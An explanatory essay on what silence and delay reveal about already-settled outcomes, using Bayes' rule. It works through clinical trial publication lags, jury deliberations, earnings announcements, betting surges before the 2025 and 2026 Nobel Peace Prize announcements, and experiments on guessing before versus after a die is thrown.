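Whether a volcano will erupt in the next 30 days is an open question. If the chance of an eruption is 10% each day, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. After 20 quiet days, the daily chance is still 10%, but only ten days remain, so the probability falls to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

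Once a question is settled, passing time doesn't reduce the opportunities for a particular outcome. If the directors voted on Monday, they have already said yes or no, and a day without news doesn't change that. The delay is evidence about how they voted only if a yes and a no would be announced at different speeds.

The *disclosure hazard* is the probability per unit of time that a still-hidden answer comes out. Let p be the probability of a yes before the silence began, S_Y(t) the probability that a yes would still be hidden at time t, and S_N(t) the same for a no. Bayes' rule then gives

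P(yes | silence to t) = pS_Y(t) / [pS_Y(t) + (1 − p)S_N(t)]

Suppose the prior probability of a yes, p, is 0.5, and the daily hazard of the outcome becoming public is 10% for a yes and 5% for a no. A yes would stay secret for ten days with probability S_Y = 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349, and a no with probability S_N = 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599. After ten days of silence, the probability of a yes is therefore 0.349 / (0.349 + 0.599), or about 37%. Each silent day multiplies the odds of a yes by 0.90 / 0.95, so the odds halve in about 13 days. If the two hazards are equal, S_Y and S_N cancel, and silence of any length leaves the forecast unchanged.

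| Days without news | Open: 10% daily chance, 30-day limit | Settled: yes 10%, no 5% | Settled: equal hazards | Settled: yes 5%, no 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 88% | 37% | 50% | 63% |
| 20 | 65% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 30 | 0% | 16% | 50% | 84% |

Silence is also uninformative if the news could not have come out yet. If a statistical agency releases its figures at 8:30 on Friday and never leaks, the hazard of an announcement is zero until then, whatever the figures are, so hearing nothing on Wednesday is not evidence about them. If the figures still haven't appeared by Friday afternoon, the delay might be quite informative.

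### Searching for something that may not be there

In the simplest case, the only possible announcement is a yes. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes someone looking for a letter that an assistant has put in one of eight desk drawers with probability 80%, and somewhere else with probability 20%. Whether the letter is in the desk is already settled, and each empty drawer extends the silence. If the letter is elsewhere, the search is certain to fail, so the probability of silence, S_N, is always 1. If it is in the desk, the probability of not finding it in the first i drawers is (8 − i)/8. The probability that it is in the desk therefore falls from 80% to 67% after four empty drawers, and to 33% after seven.

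Meanwhile, the probability that the letter is in the *next* drawer rises from 10% at the start to 17% after four empty drawers and 33% after seven. Similarly, a forecaster waiting for a leak can become more confident that there is nothing to leak, yet be more likely to hear something tomorrow than on the first day.

Falk and colleagues gave 61 students this problem and a matching one about a late-night bus that may have stopped running. Only 12 got both directions right, and nobody who had to give numbers got them all right. In two-thirds of the answers, the student held one of the probabilities constant. One wrote that the chance of the letter being in the desk was 80%, "and that's it!" Falk and colleagues think these students saw the probability as a property of the desk, like its color, when it really described what the searcher knew.

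The problem became easier when the researchers redrew the desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, and made the letter equally likely to be in any of the ten. After four drawers are found empty, six remain and four of those are unlocked, so the answer is 4/6. A third of a new group of 54 students solved this version, but none of them could then solve the bus problem.

### Why good news often comes out first

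The two hazards usually differ because whoever knows the answer cares what other people believe. Suppose a company would publish a good result at once and hide a bad one forever. If everybody knows that the company has its result, they can infer from a single day of silence that the result is bad. This leads to what economists call unraveling, in which companies with mediocre results also publish so that nobody assumes their results are terrible.

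According to the literature survey in Kolb and Zhou (2026), *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps*, unraveling can fail if outsiders aren't sure that the company has a result yet. A company with bad news can then pass for one that is still waiting. If there is a 60% chance that the company has the result, and it would announce only good news, the probability of silence is 0.4 when the result is good (S_Y) and 1 when it is bad (S_N). Silence then lowers a 50% forecast of a good result to 29%.

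Good news doesn't always come first, though. Kolb and Zhou model someone who receives a single piece of evidence, at a random moment, about a situation that keeps changing. If the evidence has a verifiable date, the holder discloses good news immediately and bad news late. Without a date, the holder may delay good news so that it looks recent. That motive matters less when the answer is fixed, but the holder may have other reasons to wait. In a model by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer that Kolb and Zhou describe, the truth is fixed and the holder may still wait, in case favorable public news makes disclosure unnecessary.

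Companies tend to announce good earnings early and bad earnings late. Kim, Pierce and Yeung (2019), in *Eleventh-Hour Earnings Management and Financial Reporting Timeliness*, cite earlier research in which 80% of companies that announced early beat expectations, while more than 70% of those that announced late fell short. These percentages are conditional on timing, so a forecaster can use them without knowing any hazard rates. The odds of good news are 4:1 for an early announcer and at best about 3:7 for a late one, so the early announcer's odds are roughly nine times as high.

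A company can also hint at its results by changing the date of its earnings announcement. IFR's *Earnings day is a moveable feast* describes a study of 18,959 cases between 2006 and 2013 in which companies rescheduled an announcement at least two weeks ahead. Those that moved it earlier had higher returns on assets and better earnings surprises than those that moved it later. Investors seem slow to react to these changes. Johnson and So (2018), cited by Kim and colleagues, found that companies that moved the date earlier beat the market by 1.3% over the following month, while those that moved it later trailed by the same amount.

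### Slow publication of negative trials

Medical researchers call the same pattern *time-lag bias*. The largest body of evidence is in Cochrane's *How long do clinical trials take to publish their results?* (2024), a review of 204 reports that followed 165,135 trials. Trials with positive results took an average of 2.0 years to publish, compared with 2.6 years for trials with negative or null results. After adjustment for other differences between trials, the hazard ratio was 1.92, meaning that at any given moment an unpublished trial was almost twice as likely to be published if its results were positive. That figure comes from only four of the reports and has a 95% confidence interval of 1.51 to 2.45.

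The formula can use a hazard ratio directly. If positive trials have r times the hazard of negative ones throughout, then S_Y = S_N^r. Suppose a trial had even odds of a positive result, and by now 30% of negative trials would have come out. With S_N at 0.7 and r at 1.92, S_Y is 0.50 and the probability of a positive result is 42%. The ends of the confidence interval give 45% and 37%.

Even years of silence are only modest evidence that a trial's result was negative, and waiting longer adds little, because so many trials are never published. Cochrane found that 47% of trials remained unpublished, and that the odds of publication were 2.69 times as high for trials with positive results. If half of all trials are positive, these figures imply that about 65% of positive trials and 41% of negative ones are eventually published. Permanent silence would then lower the probability of a positive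 result only from 50% to about 37%.

Most of the delay seems to come after the result is fixed. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis (1998) followed randomized trials and found that researchers took a median of 1.0 years to submit a completed positive trial and 1.6 years to submit a negative one. Journals then took 0.8 years to publish the positive trials and 1.1 years to publish the negative ones. The researchers' delay was the larger part, so someone who knows that a paper is already with a journal can infer less from the remaining wait.

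Jefferson, Fairhurst and Cooper (2016), in *No difference found in time to publication by statistical significance*, however, found that significance made no difference to how long trials took to be published. Their sample included only trials published in four leading general medical journals over one year. A forecaster assessing a trial that has not reported results also needs to account for trials that were never published, so the Cochrane figures are a better guide here.

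### Delay before the answer is fixed

A long wait can also come before the outcome is settled. The wait is then a sign of how the decision is going, and the decision can still change.

Jury deliberation is the best-known example. Lawyers have a rule of thumb that the longer a jury stays out, the more likely it is to acquit. The Australian law professor Rick Sarre described this rule to Crikey, but also called the matter "simply unpredictable". The site's examples fit the rule. Jurors took 57 minutes to convict James Gargasoulas, who had driven a car into pedestrians in Melbourne. Gable Tostee's jury deliberated for four days, told the judge that it couldn't agree, resumed deliberating, and acquitted him.

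Data from real juries are scarce, and most researchers have had to use mock juries with time limits. *Time to Deliberate* (Brunell, Dave and Morgan, 2007) uses court records from Multnomah County, Oregon, that give the start and end of almost every deliberation from 1973 to 1976. Brunell, Dave and Morgan expected verdicts for the prosecution or the plaintiff to take longer, because that side has the burden of proof. Verdicts finding the defendant liable did take longer in 657 civil trials (hazard ratio 0.57), but guilty verdicts came faster in 473 criminal trials (hazard ratio 1.22).

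So the rule of thumb has some support in criminal cases, but the effect is small. Suppose the odds of conviction are 2:1 when the jury retires. By the time half of acquitting juries would have returned, the probability of conviction has dropped from 67% to 63%, and by the time 90% would have returned, it is 54%. In a civil case the same waits should make a forecaster more confident that the plaintiff will win. Even these numbers are a little artificial, because Brunell and colleagues compared verdicts while holding constant whether the jury was unanimous, which nobody in the corridor knows. (Oregon juries could usually decide by ten votes to two.)

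A long deliberation is mainly a sign of disagreement. In *Inferring models of opinion dynamics from aggregated jury data*, Burghardt, Rand and Girvan (2019) combined the Oregon records with more than 2,000 civil trials from San Francisco. Deliberations were shortest when the final vote was unanimous for either side, and longest when the vote was close to the threshold for a hung jury, one that fails to reach a verdict. They also found that average deliberation time grows with the square root of trial length, so a jury typically takes about twice as long to decide after a trial four times as long. Three days of deliberation may therefore be slow after a short trial but ordinary after a long one.

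A forecaster who considers only guilty and not guilty will miss a third possible outcome, a hung jury. The National Center for State Courts (2002) collected questionnaires from 382 felony trials in four American jurisdictions. In trials with a single charge, 59% of juries convicted, 29% acquitted and 12% hung. No juries hung in the cases jurors rated clearest, but 24% hung on at least one charge in the cases they rated closest.

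The formula extends to three outcomes if each prior probability is multiplied by its own S. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of convicting juries, 25% of acquitting juries and 70% of juries that eventually hang would still be out after two days. The probabilities become 43% for conviction, 26% for acquittal and 31% for a hung jury. The delay mainly raises the probability of a hung jury and changes the balance between conviction and acquittal much less.

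Once jurors have sealed a verdict for the night, further delay gives no evidence about what it is. The judge will open it at nine the next morning whether it is guilty or not guilty, so twelve more hours of silence have a likelihood ratio of 1. Before the verdict is sealed, though, delay could help cause the outcome as well as indicate it. If the judge had sent Tostee's jury home when it first reported a deadlock, for example, it would not have acquitted him.

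The division is less clear for trials and earnings. *Publication bias, time-lag bias, and place-of-publication bias in social intervention research* examined Swedish articles and found that those with significant findings appeared an average of 60.8 months after the research began, against 69.6 months for the others. The difference was not statistically significant. The non-significant studies had also followed their participants for about four months longer, so nearly half of the nine-month gap may have come before there was any result to hide. Ioannidis likewise found that trials that ran long often had few events to count and failed to reach significance, while those that ended early had significant results.

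Late good news about earnings is puzzling, since a company that has beaten expectations has every reason to say so promptly. But the earnings figure may not be final when the year ends, and Kim and colleagues tested the theory that some of these companies were using the extra time to improve it. Companies can change their real activities, such as spending, only before the year ends, and these changes had no relation to late announcements. Companies with late good news did make more favorable discretionary accounting adjustments, and the link was strongest for changes to the estimated tax bill, one of the last accounts that companies close. Kim and colleagues do not claim that the adjustments caused the delays. But if the theory is right, some companies that announce good news late are still changing their earnings figure during the delay, so the outcome is not yet settled.

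### When nobody knows the hazards

An obvious objection to all this arithmetic is that forecasters rarely know the hazards. Clinical trials are unusual in leaving thousands of comparable cases behind. For a one-off board vote or a secret committee, the hazards are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them:

| Daily hazard if yes | Daily hazard if no | Probability of yes after ten silent days, starting from 50% |
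|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 5% | 56% |
| 5% | 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 5% | 37% |
| 20% | 5% | 15% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 49% |
| 20% | 10% | 24% |

The last two rows have the same ratio of hazards as the 10% and 5% case, so knowing that good news comes out "twice as fast" is not enough to interpret silence. If hardly anything leaks, ten days of silence provide almost no evidence about the outcome.

A forecaster who can't choose between rows should average S_Y and S_N across them, then put those averages into the formula. Suppose there is an even chance that the board leaks at the 10% and 5% rates, and an even chance that its members keep every result secret until the official date. After 30 silent days, this method gives a forecast of 46%. The forecast would be 16% if the board were known to be leaky and 50% if it were known to be secretive, but averaging those two forecasts gives 33%, which is too low because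 the silence is also evidence about which kind of board this is. A leaky board would stay quiet for 30 days only 13% of the time, so the probability that the board is secretive has risen to 89%.

The forecast was also 46% after ten days. With this much doubt about whether anyone would talk, a longer silence mostly shows that nobody talks, and the forecast barely changes. If the forecaster considers either answer equally likely to come out sooner, it shouldn't change at all. A large change is reasonable only when there is a record of similar cases in which one answer reliably came out first, and that record has to include the answers that never came out.

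## Two overnight betting surges before the Nobel Peace Prize, 2025 and 2026

The five-member Norwegian Nobel Committee chooses the Peace Prize winner days or weeks before announcing it in October. In the meantime, people bet on the winner in prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, where a share pays $1 if its outcome occurs, so a price of 5 cents corresponds to a probability of about 5%. In both 2025 and 2026, an outsider's price rose steeply on the night before the announcement, but only the 2025 outsider won.

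### The Gaza deal and the 2025 choice

In 2025 the committee held its last meeting on Monday 6 October. On Wednesday Donald Trump, who had campaigned openly for the prize, announced a ceasefire and hostage deal between Israel and Hamas. On Friday at 11:00 the committee named María Corina Machado, the leader of Venezuela's opposition.

The deal came two days too late to affect the choice. L'Orient Today's *Nobel peace committee had last meeting on Monday* (2025) reports that the committee had no more meetings planned, and quotes the historian Asle Sveen as saying the deal had "absolutely no impact". The members could in principle have met again, but according to a Reuters report in The Standard (2025), they usually debate for months and were unlikely to rush.

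Trump had presented a peace plan on 29 September, and Wednesday's deal could still have been evidence that the talks were further along on Monday than many people thought. That would have helped a forecaster only if the committee's members knew on Monday how well the talks were going. If they knew only what was in the newspapers, a forecaster who had read the same newspapers would already have taken that into account. Kristian Berg Harpviken, the committee's non-voting secretary, also said that the prize was mainly for "work done in 2024 and prior years", before Trump returned to office. A forecaster who had given Trump a 3% chance and, for these reasons, gave the deal a likelihood ratio of 1.1 would have moved to 3.3%.

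Sources differ on when the committee chose Machado. The Standard says that the committee usually decides in August or September but that the 2025 decision came later. Bloomberg's *Unusual Polymarket Bets on Peace Prize Winner Spur Probe* (2025) cites local media reports that the committee decided on the Monday. According to L'Orient Today, it typically decides several days or even weeks before its last meeting. A spokesman said only that the members had made "the final touches" on the Monday, and that the committee never discloses when it decides.

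Wednesday's deal came too late to affect the decision on any of these accounts. The committee could have considered the plan of 29 September if it decided on Monday, but not if it decided in mid-September. The date of the decision also affects how we should interpret a leak. If the committee chose the winner on Monday, the name had less than four days to leak. If it chose weeks earlier and nobody bet on the name until the last night, then either the leak came from something that happened late, such as preparing the announcement, or the bettor chose to wait.

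### Machado's overnight rise

Bets on Machado surged shortly after midnight on Friday, Norwegian time. Her odds on Polymarket rose from 3.74% to 72.9%, according to *Hvem kan vinne når Trump ikke vinner?*, an article by Akkan and Bakken (2026) for the broadcaster NRK. AFP's *Nobel Institute Confirms Leak of Peace Prize Winner* reports that the rise took less than two hours. People knew that the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had nominated Machado, but no expert or media outlet had listed her among the favorites.

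Most of the people who bet on Machado that night probably had no inside knowledge. Fouche (2026), in *Nobel Committee says Peace Prize winner likely revealed early by digital spying*, relays Harpviken's account that others followed one initial bet, quickly raising the total to about $2.2 million. MercoPress' *Betting spike ahead of Machado’s Nobel Peace Prize* (2026) mentions an account that reportedly staked nearly $70,000 and made about $30,000. If the account held its shares until the announcement, it paid an average of about 70 cents each, so it must have bought most of them after the price had risen. That looks like copying earlier bettors, although 70 cents would also be a good price for someone certain of the result.

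The Norwegian Nobel Institute, which Harpviken directs and which supports the committee, began an inquiry the same day. The committee's chairman, Jørgen Watne Frydnes, doubted that there had been a leak "in the entire history of the prize", according to Dawn's *Nobel institute to probe possible leaks over peace prize*. By Saturday Harpviken was calling espionage "highly likely", RNZ's *Possible Nobel leak was 'likely' espionage* (2025) reported. Bloomberg's *Norway Suspects Espionage in Nobel Peace Prize Winner Breach* (2025) reported on Monday that cyber espionage was the leading suspicion and that the inquiry was still open.

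In January 2026, the institute concluded that a digital breach was the most likely cause. Even with help from one of Norway's intelligence agencies, it had not found out who obtained the name, how they did it, whether they worked for a state, or whether they wanted to make money or embarrass the prize. Harpviken says in Orain's *The Nobel Institute confirms that the Machado prize was leaked* (2026) that he is "very confident" that nobody inside leaked the name.

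The institute inferred from the bets that there had been a leak. Its spokesman told AFP that because several people had staked significant money hours before the announcement, the institute could "say with certainty" that someone had obtained the information illegally. A forecaster who already knows about the surge therefore shouldn't count the institute's confirmation as separate evidence that such surges come from leaks.

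The inference is still strong because Machado won. If the surge had been baseless, her chance of winning would have been only the earlier 3.74%. Someone who saw the surge and thought there was just a 10% probability that a leak had caused it should have raised that probability to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0374), or 75%, after the announcement. Someone who started at 50% should have raised it to 96%.

### Navalnaya's rise and Pillay's win

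The 2026 prize had 287 candidates. The markets surged well before the final night that year, without a leak. Prediction News' *Kalshi traders briefly favor Carney for Nobel Peace Prize over Trump* (2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, briefly became the favorite on 28 September after taking a public stand against Trump. It is unclear when the committee last met in 2026, so some traders may have thought that Carney could still win over its members. By 6 October he was no longer among the top eight names in Kalshi View's *2026 Nobel Peace Prize winner* (2026). A Sudanese volunteer network, the Emergency Response Rooms, led with 16%, and Yulia Navalnaya, the widow of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, had 4.5%.

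The night before the announcement on Friday 9 October, Navalnaya's odds on Polymarket rose from 5% to 45% within minutes. Akkan and Bakken wrote that morning that it was uncertain whether anyone had nominated her. Part of the rise seems to have disappeared before the result came out. At some point that day, while betting was still open, Navalnaya led Polymarket's *Nobel Peace Prize Winner 2026* market at 25.9%, followed by Mykola Kuleba of the charity Save Ukraine at 17.4%.

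The committee named the South African lawyer Navi Pillay at 11:00 (Kleinschmidt, *Der Friedensnobelpreis geht an die südafrikanische Juristin Navanethem Pillay*, 2026). She had been a judge on several international courts and the UN's top human rights official (Political Wire, *Navi Pillay Wins Nobel Peace Prize*, 2026). Pillay was not among the twelve leading names on Polymarket, the last of which stood at about 2%, so her price was presumably no higher.

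Nobody seems to have publicly explained the Navalnaya surge. It could have begun with a rumour, one rich person's hunch, or an attempt to manipulate the price. It could even have come from a real leak of partial information, such as a shortlist that included her.

### What the two moves imply

If prices are read as probabilities, the likelihood ratio implied by a move is the new odds divided by the old odds.

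| | Machado, 2025 | Navalnaya, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price before the surge | 3.74% | 5% |
| Price after the surge | 72.9% | 45% |
| Odds before | 0.039 | 0.053 |
| Odds after | 2.69 | 0.82 |
| Implied likelihood ratio | about 69 | about 15.5 |
| Result | Won | Lost |

These ratios measure how strongly traders reacted, which may differ from how strongly they should have reacted. When Navalnaya was at 25.9%, the implied ratio was only 6.6, though the committee's choice had not changed.

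To work out what a surge is really worth, a forecaster needs the probability that a leak caused it. Call this s, and let p be the price beforehand. Suppose that a leak always gives the right name, and that a surge from any other source says nothing about who won. Then

P(win | surge) = s + (1 − s) × p

and the likelihood ratio is 1 + s / [(1 − s) × p]. By this formula the price of 72.9% was reasonable for Machado if s was about 72%, and the price of 45% was reasonable for Navalnaya if s was about 42%. For a candidate who starts at 5%, the results are:

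| Probability that a leak caused the surge | Forecast after the surge | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 1 |
| 10% | 14.5% | 3.2 |
| 25% | 29% | 7.7 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 21 |
| 90% | 90.5% | 181 |

Because bettors imitate each other, a surge that starts with a hunch can look just like one that starts with a leak. Polymarket's trades are public, though the traders use pseudonyms. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) describes AI bots that look for signs of insider trading and alert people to bet the same way. The height of the peak may therefore reflect how many people were watching more than how much anyone knew. The first large order is better evidence of a leak, especially if it came from a new account that bet on nothing else.

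Copying also gives people a reason to fake a leak. Someone who bought Navalnaya at 5 cents and sold at 45 cents would have got back nine times their stake without knowing who had won. There is no evidence that anyone did this in 2026, but the publicity in 2025 had made it an obvious thing to try.

### How often large bets on outsiders are right

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective examined 66,425 "longshot" bets on Polymarket, meaning purchases of at least $2,500 within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. Of these, 14% won. The win rate was 27.6% in political markets decided by an institution or a small group, and 52% in military markets. The Nobel committee is a small group, but the Collective counts awards as culture, where longshots won more often than the 25% rate for politics as a whole.

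So even where insiders exist, most large bets on unlikely outcomes lose. The 27.6% win rate is also not far above the 23.5% for elections and other matters that the public decides, where hardly anyone can know the result early. The Collective attributes much of the success in those markets to ordinary mispricing, as when traders underestimated Trump in 2024. Mispricing is a less convincing explanation for the military markets, since bets priced at 35 cents or less should not win half the time.

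The Collective also found that in military markets, winning longshots outnumbered losing ones in most of the last twelve hours before closing. This evidence is weaker than it looks because many of these markets close early when the event happens, so counting back from the close selects bets that were about to win. The Nobel announcement is made at a fixed time, so a count of Nobel bets from the night before would not have this bias.

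Mitts and Ofir (2026), in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, report a much higher success rate. They screened over 93,000 Polymarket markets and flagged 210,718 pairings of an account with a market as suspicious, and these won 69.9% of the time. Some of their examples are settled questions much like the Nobel. One user, for instance, bought heavily into Taylor Swift's engagement in the days before Swift announced it. But profitability was one of the five signals they used for flagging, so part of the high win rate is built in. A forecaster looking at a surge at one in the morning can't yet see whether the bets will be profitable. (Mitts and Ofir say themselves that they can't rule out coincidence.)

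A more direct measure is the share of a price's total movement that happens before the news is public. By this measure, Machado's price covered 72% of the distance from 3.74% to 100% overnight. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, tried to calculate a score of this kind for 12,708 Polymarket markets in areas where insiders are likely. Only 88 markets gave a score, and only 12 of those scores held up when the assumed time of the news moved slightly. The typical score was negative, meaning that the price had moved away from the right answer before the news, partly because the price of a "will it happen by this date?" market naturally falls while nothing happens. The score can't be used on the night itself, since calculating it requires knowing the answer.

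None of these studies gives a value of s for a surge the night before a Nobel announcement. The closest comparison is the large bets in the Collective's data, which suggest that the traders were not sceptical enough on either night.

### What the 2025 leak should have changed

Before October 2025, someone who shared Frydnes's view of the prize's history would have put s close to zero, and Machado's win should have raised that estimate a great deal. Someone with no opinion, who considered every value of s from 0 to 1 equally likely, would have moved from an average of 50% to 65%.

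By the following October, the institute had tightened its security, which should have made leaks rarer. Traders also remembered Machado, which should have made false surges more common. Both changes would lower s, which depends on how often surges come from leaks rather than other causes. If leaks became half as frequent and false surges twice as frequent, the odds that a surge came from a leak would fall by a factor of four, taking s from 65% to about 32%. The forecast for Navalnaya would then be 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.05, or about 35%. Someone who was certain that the new security prevented leaks should have stayed at 5%.

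Outsiders can't easily judge how effective the new security was. According to Orain, the institute said it had planned many of the measures before the leak but had not yet carried them out, and it declined to give details. Because the institute never learned how the name got out in 2025, it couldn't be sure it had fixed the right weakness.

Pillay's win should have lowered the estimate of s. For the person who started with no opinion and treats the two years as alike, the average drops from 65% to 48%. But there is still a 90% probability that s lies between 11% and 86%, so one hit and one miss are very little evidence of how far to trust the next surge.

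Navalnaya's loss doesn't show that 45% was too high, because a candidate with a 45% chance loses more often than not. We would need to score many such forecasts to tell whether prices overreact. Pillay's low price doesn't prove that the new security worked, because we would also expect a low price if someone stole the name but didn't bet on it.

Both cases are known mainly because an outsider's price jumped. If a leak had pointed to a candidate already at 60%, the price might have drifted up to 80% without raising suspicion. A fair estimate of how often leaks reach the market would have to include any such years, and the years in which nothing happened overnight.

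## Why people treat a past unknown differently from a future one

Someone who bets on the Peace Prize the night before the announcement is guessing about a decision that the committee has already made. Psychologists call guessing an unknown past outcome *postdiction*. With a fair die, as with the covered coin, postdiction is exactly as hard as prediction. Yet in many experiments people have clearly preferred one to the other, though not always the same one.

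### Guessing before and after a throw

The earliest experiments used bets on dice. Strickland, Lewicki and Katz (1966) found that people bet more before a throw than after it, as Schütze, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) recount in *Illusion of Control*. Rothbart and Snyder (1970) asked one group to bet before rolling a die, and another to bet after rolling it but before seeing the number. According to Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, those who bet before rolling were more confident in their guesses and staked significantly more money. Rothbart and Snyder attributed this to magical thinking, in which people feel they can influence the die until it lands.

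In three studies, Brun and Teigen (1990), *Prediction and postdiction preferences in guessing*, asked people whether they would rather guess the toss of a die, the sex of a child or the winner of a match before or after the event. Most preferred to guess before, whatever the consequences of the guess and however long they had to wait for the answer. Most also agreed that predictions are more exciting, and that being wrong is more uncomfortable when the event has already happened.

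Heath and Tversky offered 184 people a choice between two $5 bets on a stock picked at random from the *Wall Street Journal*. They could guess whether its price would go up or down tomorrow, or whether it had gone up or down yesterday, without checking the paper. One participant in ten, selected at random, played the bet for real. Of the 184, 67% chose to bet on tomorrow's price, far more than we would expect if people had no preference.

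### Real dice give a different answer

Rowley, McColgan and colleagues pointed out in *Guessing Chance Events* that most research of this kind asks people to imagine an uncertain event. They ran four experiments, three of them with a real die.

| Experiment | Participants | Die | When most preferred to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 undergraduates and 28 older adults | Imagined | Before the throw |
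| 2 | 64 children aged 6 to 8 | Real | After the throw |
| 3 | 51 children aged 5 and 6 | Real | After the throw |
| 4 | Groups of 46 and 93 teenagers aged 15 to 17, plus 17 college students | Real | After the throw |

In the real games, everyone practised guessing once before a throw and once after, then chose when to guess in the last round. A lucky practice guess could have influenced that choice, so in Experiments 2 and 4 the researchers left out people who got exactly one practice guess right. Including them made no difference. The result for adults is based on only 17 people, and its p-value of .006 is what a one-tailed test would give if 14 of them chose to guess after the throw.

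*Guessing imagined and live chance events* (Robinson, Pendle and colleagues, 2009), the journal version, adds a direct comparison of real and imagined dice. Among 82 seventeen-year-olds, a preference for guessing after the throw was more common with a real die than with an imagined one. Robinson and colleagues suggest that people are bad at imagining how they would feel, and that once a real die has landed, its number seems less ambiguous. Adults who played the real game tended to say they felt uneasy guessing an outcome that didn't exist yet.

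This doesn't fully explain the earlier results. The real games included practice rounds and the imagined one didn't, so the practice may have changed people's preferences. According to Heath and Tversky, Rothbart and Snyder's participants also rolled a real die, and they still bet more before the throw than after it.

Two larger studies also failed to find the original effect. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion*, ran online lotteries with 794 and 800 people. Each player had three numbers from 1 to 6 and won 20 cents if the computer's number was among them. Some players got their numbers before the computer drew and others afterwards, while the result was still hidden. In the first lottery, players who got their numbers before the draw rated their chances at about 5.6 on a nine-point scale, and the others at about 5.4. In the second, which used a seven-point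 scale of confidence, the averages were 4.5 and 4.6. These differences are small enough to be noise, and they point in opposite directions.

Schütze and colleagues found the reverse of the 1966 result. They gave 420 students in Rostock a notional €40, with which they could buy up to ten lottery tickets at €4 each. A single throw of a die, with even odds, decided whether every ticket paid €9 or nothing, and one response in ten was paid out for real. In the main groups, students bought 3.93 tickets on average if the die had already landed and 3.26 if it hadn't. Almost all the difference came from students whose winning numbers the experimenter had picked, who bought 3.71 tickets after the throw and 2.63 before it.

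This is only weak evidence that people prefer bets on the past. The effect of timing was not significant in an analysis that also accounted for who picked the numbers (p = 0.11). Timing also didn't vary within a session, so differences between the lecture audiences might have produced the result.

The results may differ partly because of how the researchers asked. Brun and Teigen's participants compared the two kinds of guess, but Klusowski's players each saw only one. Fox and Ulkumen describe a similar pattern in bets on urns. People who can choose between an urn with a known mix of balls and one with an unknown mix usually prefer the known one, but the preference shrinks or disappears when separate groups each price only one of the bets. People may likewise dislike guessing about the past only when they can compare it with a bet on the future. That would explain the results of the online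 lotteries, but not those of Rothbart and Snyder's experiment, which also used separate groups.

### Do people think they control the die?

The *illusion of control* is the belief that one can influence a chance outcome. It would explain why people bet more before a throw, since few people think they can change a die that has landed. Brun and Teigen concluded that it may be part of the explanation for dice, but they found the same preference when another person threw the die and when people guessed the sex of a child. Heath and Tversky's participants can hardly have thought they controlled the stock market. Robinson and colleagues, using real dice, found that people preferred to guess after the throw even when they threw the die themselves.

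The illusion of control may also be weaker than textbooks suggest. The most famous evidence for it is psychologist Ellen Langer's 1975 report that people who had chosen their own lottery tickets were more reluctant to sell or exchange them. Klusowski and colleagues object that the tickets showed different football players, letters or symbols, so people may have just liked the ones they chose. They may also have expected more regret if they gave up a ticket they had chosen and it then won.

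In 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 people, Klusowski and colleagues found that choosing rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted, unless it actually improved their chances. The few exceptions came from people's existing beliefs. Someone who thinks the middle ticket is lucky will take it if allowed to choose, but will probably get a different one if the experimenter hands out tickets at random. Choosers therefore end up more confident on average, even though the act of choosing didn't affect anyone's confidence.

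Economists have had similar results. In *Click'n'Roll*, Filippin and Crosetto let some participants in a risk-taking game control how the uncertainty was resolved, and found no evidence of an illusion of control. Schütze's students did buy more tickets when they picked the winning numbers (4.29 against 3.22). But the effects of timing varied with personality traits such as sensation seeking, so Schütze and colleagues hesitate to conclude that the students believed they had control. The students may just have enjoyed taking part.

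### The competence hypothesis

Heath and Tversky instead propose the *competence hypothesis*, which says that when two bets seem equally likely to win, people prefer the one on a subject where they feel knowledgeable. How knowledgeable people feel depends on what they know compared with what anyone could know. Nobody can know tomorrow's stock price, so people don't feel ignorant when they guess it. They do feel ignorant when they have to guess yesterday's price, because it is in the newspaper.

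"Preference and Belief" (Heath and Tversky, 1991) attributes the difference mainly to credit and blame. A football expert who picks the winner can take credit for it, and can call a wrong pick an upset. Someone who knows nothing about football gets little credit for a right answer, because it was a guess, and looks ignorant after a wrong one. Only later events can prove a prediction wrong, but "in postdiction, you could be wrong right now", because the outcome is already settled.

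In one experiment, 55 students answered 30 multiple-choice questions and said how confident they were in each answer. They could then bet on their answer or on a lottery whose chance of winning matched their confidence, such as a 75% lottery for a student who was 75% confident. Students mostly chose the lottery when their confidence was below about 65% and bet on their own answers when it was higher. A simple dislike of vague probabilities can't explain this, because people's confidence in their own answers is always vaguer than a lottery's stated odds, so students would have preferred the lottery at every confidence level.

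The hypothesis works well for stocks and trivia but fails for real dice, where it predicts that people will feel more ignorant after the throw and want to guess before it. In *Agency Affects Adults’, But Not Children’s, Guessing Preferences*, Harris, Rowley and colleagues (2011) therefore looked for conditions in which it might still hold. They invented a game with five pens that look identical but contain different colors of ink. Someone picks a pen and draws a circle behind a screen, and the player wins a small prize for guessing the color. Players could guess before anyone picked a pen or after the circle was finished.

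| Players | Who picked the pen | Guess before | Guess after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | The player | 79 | 45 |
| Adults | The experimenter, but the player drew | 13 | 16 |
| Adults | The experimenter, who also drew | 27 | 38 |
| Children aged 4 to 6 | The player | 7 | 16 |
| Children aged 4 to 6 | The experimenter, who also drew | 5 | 24 |

Of the adults who picked their own pen and drew with it, 64% wanted to guess first. When the experimenter picked the pen and drew with it, 42% wanted to guess first, which isn't reliably different from half. Harris and colleagues conclude that the competence hypothesis applies to games of chance only when people feel responsible for the outcome. An adult who picked the pen may feel that others expect them to know its color.

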